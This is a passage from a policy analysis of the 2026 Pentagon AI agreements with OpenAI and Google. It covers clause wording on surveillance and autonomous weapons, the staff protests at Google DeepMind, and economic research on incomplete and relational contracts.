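So the answer depends mostly on the drafting. The sentence about human control refers to Pentagon policy without a date, while the sentence about testing names the 2023 version. A judge could conclude that the parties knew how to specify a version and did so only for testing. The swarm would then have to pass the 2023 tests, but a model could direct it without human control. Even if OpenAI convinced the judge that the 2023 version also applied to human control, it would still have to show that "human judgment" in that version means "human control".

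Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who sees little protection in the references to policy because the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants".

The unpublished text could settle much of this. It might define "applicable law" as the law on 27 February 2026, make the 2023 directive part of the contract, or say which clause prevails when two conflict. Howard and Versweyveld find it unlikely that OpenAI has an unpublished clause freezing the law at that date, since the company presumably published its best evidence. Mulligan's statement would not be enough by itself, because she described what OpenAI intended and a court would want to know what the Pentagon had agreed to.

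### The surveillance clause

The original surveillance clause mostly listed existing law. It said that intelligence work involving "private information" would comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It also ruled out domestic law enforcement, except where the law allows the military to take part.

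The Pentagon already had to obey everything on the list, so the list gave OpenAI at most a contractual remedy. Almost any surveillance programme also has some written procedure, so few would count as "unconstrained". Phone-location records that data brokers sell to anyone who pays may not count as "private information".

Fortune (2026) reported that legal experts saw a possible gap in the law on large-scale analysis of Americans' data. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI might enable lawful surveillance.

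### What the March additions changed

On 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

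The promise not to monitor Americans with bought data is probably the strongest limit in the published text. It goes beyond current law and covers much of what Amodei said the Pentagon had refused to put in Anthropic's contract. Because the sentence records the Pentagon's own understanding, the Pentagon's lawyers would find it harder to claim later that the parties had meant something narrower.

The first sentence, however, begins "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, says these words could reinforce the ban or put a condition on it. She thinks the rest of the agreement favours reading them as a condition, which leaves the Pentagon to interpret the limit. Officials could then argue that the agreement permits any legal use of bought data. A judge might well reject that argument because it would make the second sentence almost useless, but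 the Pentagon could apply its own interpretation first.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" cause a different problem. An analyst might, for example, ask a model to search millions of purchased phone records for anyone who has visited a certain foreign embassy, and the answer might name several hundred Americans. If the analyst was looking for foreign agents, the Pentagon could say it had not intentionally spied on Americans. Tillipman warns that without a definition of "domestic surveillance" that covers such foreseeable results, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". Tech Policy Press also asked how the clause would affect Americans whose details turn up incidentally in large datasets.

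Some such qualifier makes sense, because one American's name in a foreign intelligence report should not put the whole department in breach of contract. But the parties could have banned searches that anyone would expect to return Americans' records, and required the Pentagon to delete any records it found by accident and report them to OpenAI.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This exclusion may be easier to enforce than a ban on surveillance, because OpenAI can check which agencies have accounts without judging what each search is for. But the exclusion is in neither of the two published sentences, so outsiders can't tell how binding it is. It also restricts agencies rather than activities. Other military units have their own intelligence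 staff, and nothing in the published wording stops them from passing results to the NSA. OpenAI could also end the exclusion by signing a new agreement.

It is unclear exactly what the Pentagon signed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report on 3 March that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision. The contract for classified networks that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit in September is dated 27 February, so it cannot show whether the parties signed the revision. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's public red lines "are also reflected in our signed agreement". He described the weapons limit as a ban on directing autonomous weapons, without the exception in the published clause.

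### How critics got the new wording

OpenAI revised the surveillance terms three days after making the deal. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash rather than formal legal or governance review. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. OpenAI staff questioned the agreement in public, and some users cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and switched to Claude, according to The Decoder. In a message to employees that he also posted online, Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

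Staff and customers won a stronger written term, though they had no legal right to change the contract. Neither OpenAI's nonprofit board nor the attorneys general who supervise it are known to have played any part. If the Pentagon did sign the new sentences, the protection they give no longer depends on employees staying angry, and they would still apply under a later chief executive.

The critics were in an unusually good position because OpenAI had published enough of the wording for lawyers to critique it in detail over a weekend. The Pentagon had also just ordered the removal of Claude, then the leading model on its classified networks, and probably did not want to lose the replacement in the same week.

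Their success was also limited. The additions covered surveillance but left the weapons clause unchanged, even though it had the same basic defect of depending on rules that the Pentagon interprets and can partly rewrite. And employees without security clearances could not object to terms they had never seen.

### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI names one remedy if the government breaks the terms: "As with any contract, we could terminate it". Suppliers under the standard government rules can rarely terminate their contracts. OpenAI's agreement is an "other transaction", which seems to fall outside those rules, but OpenAI can terminate it only if the parties negotiated that right, and OpenAI has not published such a clause.

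OpenAI could use even a clear right to terminate only after discovering a breach, and by then the surveillance or the strike would have happened. Terminating would also mean withdrawing the whole system, including the parts that officials were using properly. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration was ready to use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told commanders to stop using it before they had a replacement.

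Trump's June memorandum made it riskier for OpenAI to leave the agreement. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum does not change OpenAI's contract, so any right the company already has should last until it agrees to a change or the contract expires. But if OpenAI switched off its models over a breach, officials could treat that as a violation of the policy.

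### Cloud servers, filters and cleared staff

OpenAI relies heavily on technical safeguards. It says it will provide its models only through the cloud and not install them on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as drones. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, including filters that it can update and use to check for violations of the red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will work with the government.

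OpenAI argues that its safety stack protects better than a usage policy. It says other developers reduced their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on written rules. The comparison with Anthropic is fair, since Anthropic had no technical control over Claude on military systems. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, the company can see a forbidden use and block it immediately, whereas a lawsuit would take months or years. Tillipman, who criticizes the agreement as a whole, thinks the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection.

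OpenAI's claim about weapons is less convincing. The company says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so a cloud-only contract excludes them. The contract seems to exclude a drone like the Russian V2U, which Just Security says can reportedly find and attack targets without a radio link. But CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that an autonomous weapon now includes the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That software could run in a data centre and send coordinates to a fairly simple drone. The cloud-only limit would not prevent this, though OpenAI's filters might.

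A filter may also block something the contract allows. The Pentagon can use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI controls a safety stack that can refuse lawful requests. The published clauses do not specify whether the Pentagon's right of use or OpenAI's control prevails. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memo suggests the Pentagon would favor its right of use, since his demand for models without usage limits could cover filters as well as contract terms.

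Altman seemed to know the arrangement was fragile. At a staff meeting in early March, he said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI is therefore best able to keep its filters while its models are clearly better than the alternatives.

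The Pentagon had already tried to limit refusals by contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document showed that both sides had signed an expanded version with the same contract number on 6 February, three weeks before the deal for classified networks. OpenAI says the released text was an early draft, it rejected the phrase, and the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the released text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle's outlet had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI's explanation may well be right, and the final text would show whether it is. Either way, the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from the safety stack that OpenAI presents as its main protection.

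The June memorandum could restrict the filters as well. A filter that stops an officer's request arguably prevents the use of the system, and making it stricter might count as a material modification. OpenAI could answer that the Pentagon accepted the filters when it signed, but if OpenAI needs approval each time it tightens them, it no longer has "full discretion". The contract dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which may explain what OpenAI can see and block, but the government blacked out the entire section before releasing the document.

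"Full discretion" also allows OpenAI to loosen the filters. The phrase protects the company from the Pentagon but doesn't oblige it to enforce its red lines, and outsiders might not know if it stopped enforcing them.

The cleared staff might notice misuse that a filter misses, such as a series of harmless-looking searches that together track a protest movement. But under the released contract, their job is mostly to help the military install and use the system, and they can work in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". Their clearances would limit what they could tell uncleared managers. The same problem may have misled Microsoft when it first reviewed its work for Israel. The staff could take a complaint to an inspector general or a congressional committee, though few people would find it easy to report a unit they worked with every day.

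### Military policy made by purchase contract

Tillipman's broader criticism applies to the government as much as to OpenAI. She calls the present system "regulation by contract". Officials and OpenAI settled terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons within a few days, then announced changes on social media. The agreement binds only those two parties.

To address part of this, OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. It also said the department would set up a working group with developers and cloud providers. Common terms would make it harder for the Pentagon to play suppliers off against one another. But the public would still have no say in the terms, and the working group would consist of the Pentagon and its suppliers.

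The 2025 contracts also gave the companies a role in policy, because they agreed to forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. Inside OpenAI, Brown took a similar view, arguing in the comments TechRadar quoted that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

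Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in his part of the Council on Foreign Relations assessment that Trump's memorandum leaves open who decides what is lawful. He wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. If Howard and Versweyveld are right about "lawful", each annual review of Directive 3000.09 could change what OpenAI's contract permits without OpenAI signing anything.

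## Google's 2026 Pentagon agreement and the staff who opposed it

On 27 April 2026, Google signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Earlier that day, news had broken that hundreds of Google employees were asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse. Google had deleted the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles the year before, so the employees could no longer cite a company rule and had to rely on their own objections and on any executives who shared them.

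### The reported terms

Outsiders know the agreement's wording only through press reports. The Information, a technology news site, first published parts of it, which Reuters could not verify, according to The Jerusalem Post. A Pentagon official confirmed to Bloomberg that the deal exists. Google said it had amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets the military's own software send requests directly to Google's models.

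Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

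A contract normally imposes a duty with "shall not" or "will not". Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who wrote that "should not" puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google could reply that the words "the parties agree" make the sentence more than a wish. Even if so, Google accepted in the clause on vetoes that it cannot stop a lawful operation, and bulk analysis of purchased data and autonomous targeting can both be lawful. The sentence could still help Google object to unlawful uses, but the law already forbids those.

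The grammar is also ambiguous, because the phrase about human oversight could apply only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the parties do not object to mass surveillance of Americans with human oversight.

Bullock also thinks Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that prevented a lawful use. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its filters, and its published terms use "shall not" in a sentence on domestic surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract and that the rest might undermine its assurances.

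Google probably can't see how the military uses the models either. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* points out that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google wouldn't see the requests or the answers.

### Alex Turner's campaign

The fullest account of the opposition comes from Turner (2026), one of its organisers, who resigned from Google DeepMind over the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he began in January by trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to American immigration agencies. He widened the campaign when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept all lawful uses.

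Turner doubted that a petition, a strike or even the resignation of a hundred research engineers would change Pichai's mind. He thought Google depended on a few people it could hardly replace, and that one of them might be enough. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who helped lead the Gemini project and had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

On 26 February, Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The same day, Turner urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people responded with a heart, and he contacted them privately about a petition asking Dean to do "everything in your power" to stop a deal without red lines. He counts about 250 signatures, while Transformer reported "over 100". Many signers also opposed warrantless surveillance of foreigners, but they left this out of the petition to improve their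 chances. Turner now regrets asking for so little.

In March Dean signed a court brief by AI professionals supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, an unusual public step for a senior executive. Turner says he introduced Dean to the brief and recruited eight of the 18 signers from DeepMind. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google, a large investor in Anthropic, did not.

Turner then took holiday to write a 25-page framework that Dean could offer Pichai as an alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It would have kept Google's AI out of systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. It would also have barred customers from using the AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals not already under investigation. Google could still have worked on logistics and missile defence. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would have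 asked for the legal memos supporting each intended use and refused any use that broke its standards.

The chief scientist would appoint seven senior employees to review military contracts. Google's cloud division would hold two seats, and the reviewers could delay a deal by up to ten days. Management could overrule them, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose that it had done so. Google could dissolve the group only after giving notice and revealing any unresolved findings.

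The plan was a sensible response to the way Google had dropped its earlier promises. Executives would have kept the final decision, which made the plan easier to accept, but they would have had to explain themselves to people who could quit. Its weakness was that the chief scientist would choose all the reviewers. Dean left Google less than five months after Turner discussed the plan with him, and his successor might have appointed reviewers who rarely objected.

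Only Turner has described what happened to the framework. He says he had lunch with Dean on 17 March and that Dean didn't take up his suggestion that Dean lead the review group. On 1 April he wrote to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan. One of them sent Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked it but said he would not hear back for months. Turner also reports that an unnamed expert in military law called the framework "actually pretty good". He tells readers to bear in mind that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

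His complaint that managers kept telling staff not to worry has some outside support. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

Turner's inference that Dean never threatened to leave is weaker. He reasons that such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But Dean may have made it privately, and Pichai may have decided that losing the Pentagon's goodwill would be worse than losing Dean.

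More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed the April letter to Pichai. They asked him to reject all classified work, since Google could not otherwise guarantee that its AI would not be used harmfully. Turner signed, though he disagreed with a complete ban and would have accepted some classified contracts with enforceable limits.

Few people resigned publicly. René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security, did so in June and wrote to colleagues that management had "lost its moral compass", as TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* reported. At the time, Turner knew of nobody besides himself who had left over the deal. Others may have done so without giving a reason.

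### How Google's leaders replied

Google did not announce the agreement to its staff. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 that night. Earlier that day, Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, had said in a short note in a routine internal newsletter that Google supported the "consensus" on lawful use of AI. According to Transformer, the note did not mention a contract.

Walker sent a longer memo the next day. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" but did not directly confirm the contract, according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026). He also argued that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a Financial Times passage quoted in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

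The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that a company spokesperson listed logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and fleet maintenance among the areas in which Google helps government agencies. Most of the protesters would probably have accepted such work. But the reported terms don't limit the Pentagon to it, and a contract that did would have addressed much of what the letter objected to.

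Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Google also said it still shared a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. This closely matches the reported contract language, which makes The Information's account more credible. But like that language, the statement gives Google no evident way to act on its view if the Pentagon disagrees.

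Walker's argument about democracies resembles the one Hassabis made when Google deleted its weapons ban. Hassabis has also long argued that trusted executives can achieve more than formal rules, but Turner thinks the agreement is strong evidence against that view. Hassabis and Dean were both senior figures when Google faced an unusually clear decision about weapons, yet staff saw no binding limit result from their influence. Turner acknowledges that they might have prevented something worse, but it is hard to think of many concessions Google had left to make.

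Turner also argues that the executives who signed the 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons should explain how staying at Google is compatible with it, admit that they no longer hold to it, or resign. The executives could reply that selling a general-purpose model to an army doesn't amount to supporting every use the army makes of it. That defence would be persuasive if Google had kept the right to refuse such uses, but it is less persuasive when Google has agreed to adjust its filters on request for a customer that openly wants more autonomous weapons.

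### The effects staff did have

In March, The New York Times reported that some at the Pentagon were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after employee protests in 2018. A former official said the Google signatures on the Anthropic brief had added to these concerns. Some in the administration feared Google might sign a broad agreement and then back out again.

A protest from eight years earlier was therefore still affecting Google's negotiations, even though the company had since deleted the policy that came out of it. Turner believes the brief delayed the deal, but any delay was short, since Google signed less than six weeks after the Times story. The officials' fears may also have made the final terms worse. A customer worried that a supplier will change its mind has good reason to demand control over the filters and a clause ruling out vetoes. No public evidence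 shows who asked for those terms, or why.

Google's withdrawal from the $100 million drone-swarm contest is better evidence that its culture could still stop a project. Bloomberg's records show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. The Pentagon wanted technology that would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for a swarm of drones. Google's entry was among those that advanced, but on 11 February the company told the government that it was pulling out. The news came out on 28 April, the day after Google signed the classified agreement.

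No published rule required Google to withdraw, because it had dropped its weapons ban a year earlier. The records don't prove that the reviewers' objections were decisive, and a prize contest is much easier to leave than a contract. Still, Google gave up a chance at military money after people inside the company considered the ethics of the work.

The reviewers could do this because they were reviewing a specific project and knew its software would control drones. Under the classified agreement, an officer could ask Gemini to help plan a drone attack without Google ever reviewing the request. Google's current test for new work is whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. As Turner points out, nobody at Google can apply that test to a use they don't know about. So the ethics review may continue to keep Google from building weapons but have almost no influence over whether the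 military uses Gemini in them.

### Why staff had less power than in 2018

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who signed | More than 4,000 | About 600 before the deal, about 1,000 a week later |
| What staff knew | The contract was running and would come up for renewal | Talks were under way, but not when Google would sign |
| Rivals' position | Few large technology companies had taken a public stand | OpenAI and xAI had signed; Anthropic had refused |
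| Known government threats | None | The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse | Google kept the agreement |

Alphabet's workforce had more than doubled in the meantime, so the share of employees who signed fell from about one in twenty to well under one in a hundred. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2026 organisers, who had much less time and mainly approached people working on AI. But they still had far fewer supporters when they asked Pichai to refuse.

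Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, partly blamed the job market. She told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. Google's staff do worry about their jobs, and 4,500 of them petitioned for protection against layoffs in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Thousands of Google workers were therefore still willing to petition Pichai, although asking for job security may feel safer than opposing a military contract.

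The job market is a poor explanation for why no group of the researchers who build Gemini is known to have threatened to leave. Rival laboratories were recruiting them, and several of the best had already left. Turner says he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay. A threat by twenty such researchers to leave for Anthropic might have worried Pichai a good deal. Turner had decided against building a large coalition because he expected Google to break it up with retention bonuses.

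Company policy explains more of the low turnout. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over its Israeli cloud contract. A third of those who signed the April letter asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. Google's silence also helped keep turnout low. A week after the signing, one DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues still didn't know about the deal.

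The government also had more power over Google than in 2018. Hegseth's January memo required any-lawful-use terms in AI contracts by 8 July, so Google could not delay its decision for long. The company had watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from other customers. One of the two designations against Anthropic was still in force when Google signed, though a California judge had suspended the other. In March, Turner had warned managers that Google's many government contracts and its antitrust cases would make it give in. Executives have not publicly said that they acted out of fear, but staff were asking them to accept a much larger risk than in 2018, when Maven was worth about $9 million.

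Google could also argue that its rivals had already agreed, so a refusal would have changed little. This was also partly true in 2018, because Palantir took over the Maven work. The Pentagon had since made it a priority to avoid depending on one supplier, as its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He thinks Google could have formed a coalition with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had shown its independence earlier, but OpenAI signed on 27 February, which left very little time.

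Government pressure was probably the most important of these changes, because it made refusing riskier for Google no matter how many employees objected. The loss of the written ban seems to have mattered less, since the Maven protesters didn't have one either. Google wrote its principles in response to their protest. But by 2026 Google's leaders had publicly argued for more military work, so a protest against it was much less likely to embarrass them.

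### Resignations and a union drive since the summer

Dean left Google in August to found a start-up, on the same day that Hassabis gave up running DeepMind. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner added a note to his essay welcoming Dean's departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon agreement.

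Liguori, who had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI for routing electricity through power grids, resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she had stopped working the day after the April deal became public, using a mix of sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Google's Israeli contract.

She also made public a DeepMind employment contract that forbids researchers to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. By early November other staff were complaining about such restrictions, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article in a newsletter sympathetic to organised labour, reports that Google is now looking to change the clause, including for people who have already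 signed it. If Google does, Liguori will have won a written change by publishing the terms, much as OpenAI's critics did in March.

DeepMind's British employees are trying to get a formal say through a union. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed the effort, Fortune (2026) reported. They wanted to stop the Pentagon and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. The vote is weak evidence of what DeepMind's staff as a whole think, since people who had already joined a union were likely to want it recognised.

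Talks on voluntary recognition went badly. On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a binding ballot. About 1,000 staff were eligible, according to WIRED's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted "in good faith from the outset". According to Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, a new law has given unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices.

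Steinhorn, writing on 1 December, expected a vote soon among about 1,200 London employees. The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on automated killing and mass surveillance. DeepMind reportedly argues that it would have to negotiate only over matters such as holidays and hours. British law mostly supports the company's position. An employer forced to recognise a union must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but has to bargain over other matters only if it agrees to.

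The union could still win more, because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace. Liguori told Steinhorn that the company could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, though she said they were not close to one. If each employee's contract included a right to refuse work, employees could enforce that right in court, and a new chief executive could not delete it the way Google deleted its AI Principles.

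A right to refuse military projects would protect the employee's conscience better than it would limit the Pentagon. Google could reassign a refused project, and much of the relevant work is not labelled military. An engineer who makes Gemini better at analysing images for hospitals may also make it better at analysing them for an air force. The right would not cover that work unless it let engineers refuse to work on Gemini itself.

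## What research on contracts and company culture has found

No contract could list every project that a DeepMind engineer might want to refuse. Economists have studied this problem in ordinary businesses for decades, and both economists and psychologists have run experiments on whether written rules make people more or less cooperative. Their findings are useful because there are few AI cases, and most involve the same handful of companies and the same government.

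### Who decides when a contract is silent

In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore started from the fact that people who sign a long-term contract can't foresee everything, or can't describe it precisely enough for a court to check. When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, the two sides have to bargain, and each side's bargaining power depends on what will happen if they don't agree. Hart and Moore's later work therefore concentrated on residual control rights, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. These normally belong to the owner of the asset in question.

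Suppose a contract bans surveillance of Americans, and an agency wants a model to search a database in which most of the people are foreigners. The contract doesn't mention mixed databases. If the developer controls the running model, it can block the search until the agency persuades it that the search is allowed. If the agency has its own copy, the search goes ahead and the developer has to complain afterwards. The outcome depends on who controls the model even though the wording is the same, so OpenAI's control over its filters may matter more than some of its contract's clauses.

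The theory fits AI contracts less well when they affect outsiders. In Hart and Moore's model, the parties change a contract only if both prefer the new terms, so renegotiation normally helps them both. But a ban on surveillance protects people who never signed the contract, and a developer and an agency could both gain by dropping it. The theory also assumes that the owner's rights are secure, whereas Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take the decision away from Anthropic.

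### Culture as a reputation

David Kreps asked why anyone would trust a firm to fill these gaps fairly. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), he gave the example of an employee who accepts a job knowing that managers will later decide much of what the work involves. The employee accepts because the firm has a reputation for using that power decently. The firm protects its reputation because future recruits will judge it by how it treats current employees.

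People can't agree in advance on what decent behaviour would be in situations they don't foresee. Kreps argued that a firm therefore needs a principle simple enough for outsiders to judge whether the firm followed it. In his account, much of a firm's culture consists of that principle and the ways the firm teaches it to staff and shows it to outsiders. A firm may have to apply the principle where it gives a poor result, because outsiders can't easily tell a sensible exception from a broken promise.

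By this standard, Anthropic's two limits on military use were well designed, because they were short and everyone could see whether the company gave them up. Outsiders have a much harder time judging its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has had nine versions in less than three years. Google's current test, whether benefits substantially outweigh harms, is an even weaker basis for a reputation, because almost any decision could be consistent with it.

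Kreps also explained how a culture could outlast the founders. Someone who takes over a firm also acquires its reputation, and has a financial reason to protect it. This suggests that written terms are not the only commitments that can survive a change of leadership, but it depends on the new leaders wanting the same customers. A reputation for refusing weapons work helped Google recruit some researchers but made some Pentagon officials reluctant to buy from the company.

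### When keeping a promise pays

Economists use the term "relational contract" for an agreement that both sides keep because they want to go on dealing with each other, whether or not a court would enforce it. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy set out the theory in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money keeps its promise if:

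**G ≤ V / r**

G is the one-off gain from breaking the promise. V is the profit the company would then lose every year because people no longer trusted it. The discount rate, r, measures how much less the company values money that arrives a year later. V divided by r is the present value of losing V every year forever.

Suppose a developer's promise not to help with surveillance adds $300 million a year to its profit by making recruiting easier and attracting customers who value the promise. At a discount rate of 10%, the promise is worth $300 million / 0.10, or $3 billion. An agency then offers the developer a single deal that would earn it $2 billion in profit if it drops the promise. The developer should refuse, but fairly small changes to the example would reverse the answer.

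| Situation | Value of keeping the promise | Gain from breaking it | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $3 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Each year there is a 5% chance that the reputation stops being worth anything | $1.9 billion | $2 billion | No |
| There is only a 50% chance that anyone finds out | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The agency also threatens to destroy $1.5 billion of the developer's other business | $3 billion | $3.5 billion | No |

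If p is the yearly chance that the reputation loses its value, the right-hand side of the condition becomes V × (1 − p) / (r + p). That gives $285 million / 0.15 in the second row.

All three changes are realistic for AI developers. Some of their leaders expect one company to pull decisively ahead within a few years, which would make a reputation whose benefits come over decades worth less to them. Classified networks make it less likely that anyone will discover a broken promise. The Pentagon has already threatened Anthropic's other business. A promise backed only by reputation is therefore probably weaker in this industry than in most.

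Nobody outside these companies has the real numbers to put into the formula, and the companies themselves may guess badly. Anthropic feared that its refusal would cost it billions, but it ended up costing little. The formula also leaves out leaders who would refuse work they think is wrong even at a loss. They can keep a promise after it becomes unprofitable, at least until investors or directors object.

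### Experiments on rules and goodwill

A contract can make a party pay damages for breaking a promise, which should make the promise more likely to be kept. But written rules may also make people less willing to do more than the rules require. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with students. One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal. Each point given was worth two to the principal. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice free.

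When the minimum was 5 points, agents gave an average of about 25 points if the principal left them free, but only 12 if the principal imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 10, they gave 23 when free and 17.5 under control. With a minimum of 20, they gave about 27 when free and 25 under control, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A weak rule lowered the average because it offended people who would have given more and required little from the rest.

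Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two weaker versions with 476 people in 2012. They also found that control reduced goodwill, but usually not enough to backfire. A larger test outside the laboratory gave even less support to the idea that control has hidden costs. In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little sign that explicit incentives had such costs.

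At an AI company, a rule requiring five safety tests might lead a team that would have run ten to stop at five. That risk seems real but modest, and a demanding rule would avoid much of it. Rules that staff ask for are also unlikely to offend them. Google's employees wanted written limits on military work, so they would hardly have taken them as a sign of management's distrust.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied late pick-ups at ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks of observation, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels (less than $3) for arriving more than ten minutes late, and the other four served as a comparison. Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents went on arriving late at the higher rate. Gneezy and Rustichini argued that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting,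 and came to see the extra time as something they could buy.

Fines don't always have this effect. Delays fell after a French city began fining late parents. The city had first consulted parents and explained that it was introducing the fine because lateness caused trouble for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could also exclude the children of parents who were persistently late.

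The comparison with AI regulation is imperfect, because a large company probably calculates the cost of a penalty whether or not anyone calls it a fine. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a developer with billions in revenue, and its executives could treat it as a price. The effect on staff may matter more, because an engineer who objects to breaking the company's safety framework has a weaker case once a lawyer has put a figure on the breach. If people at AI companies react as the parents did, repealing the penalty would not restore their earlier attitude.

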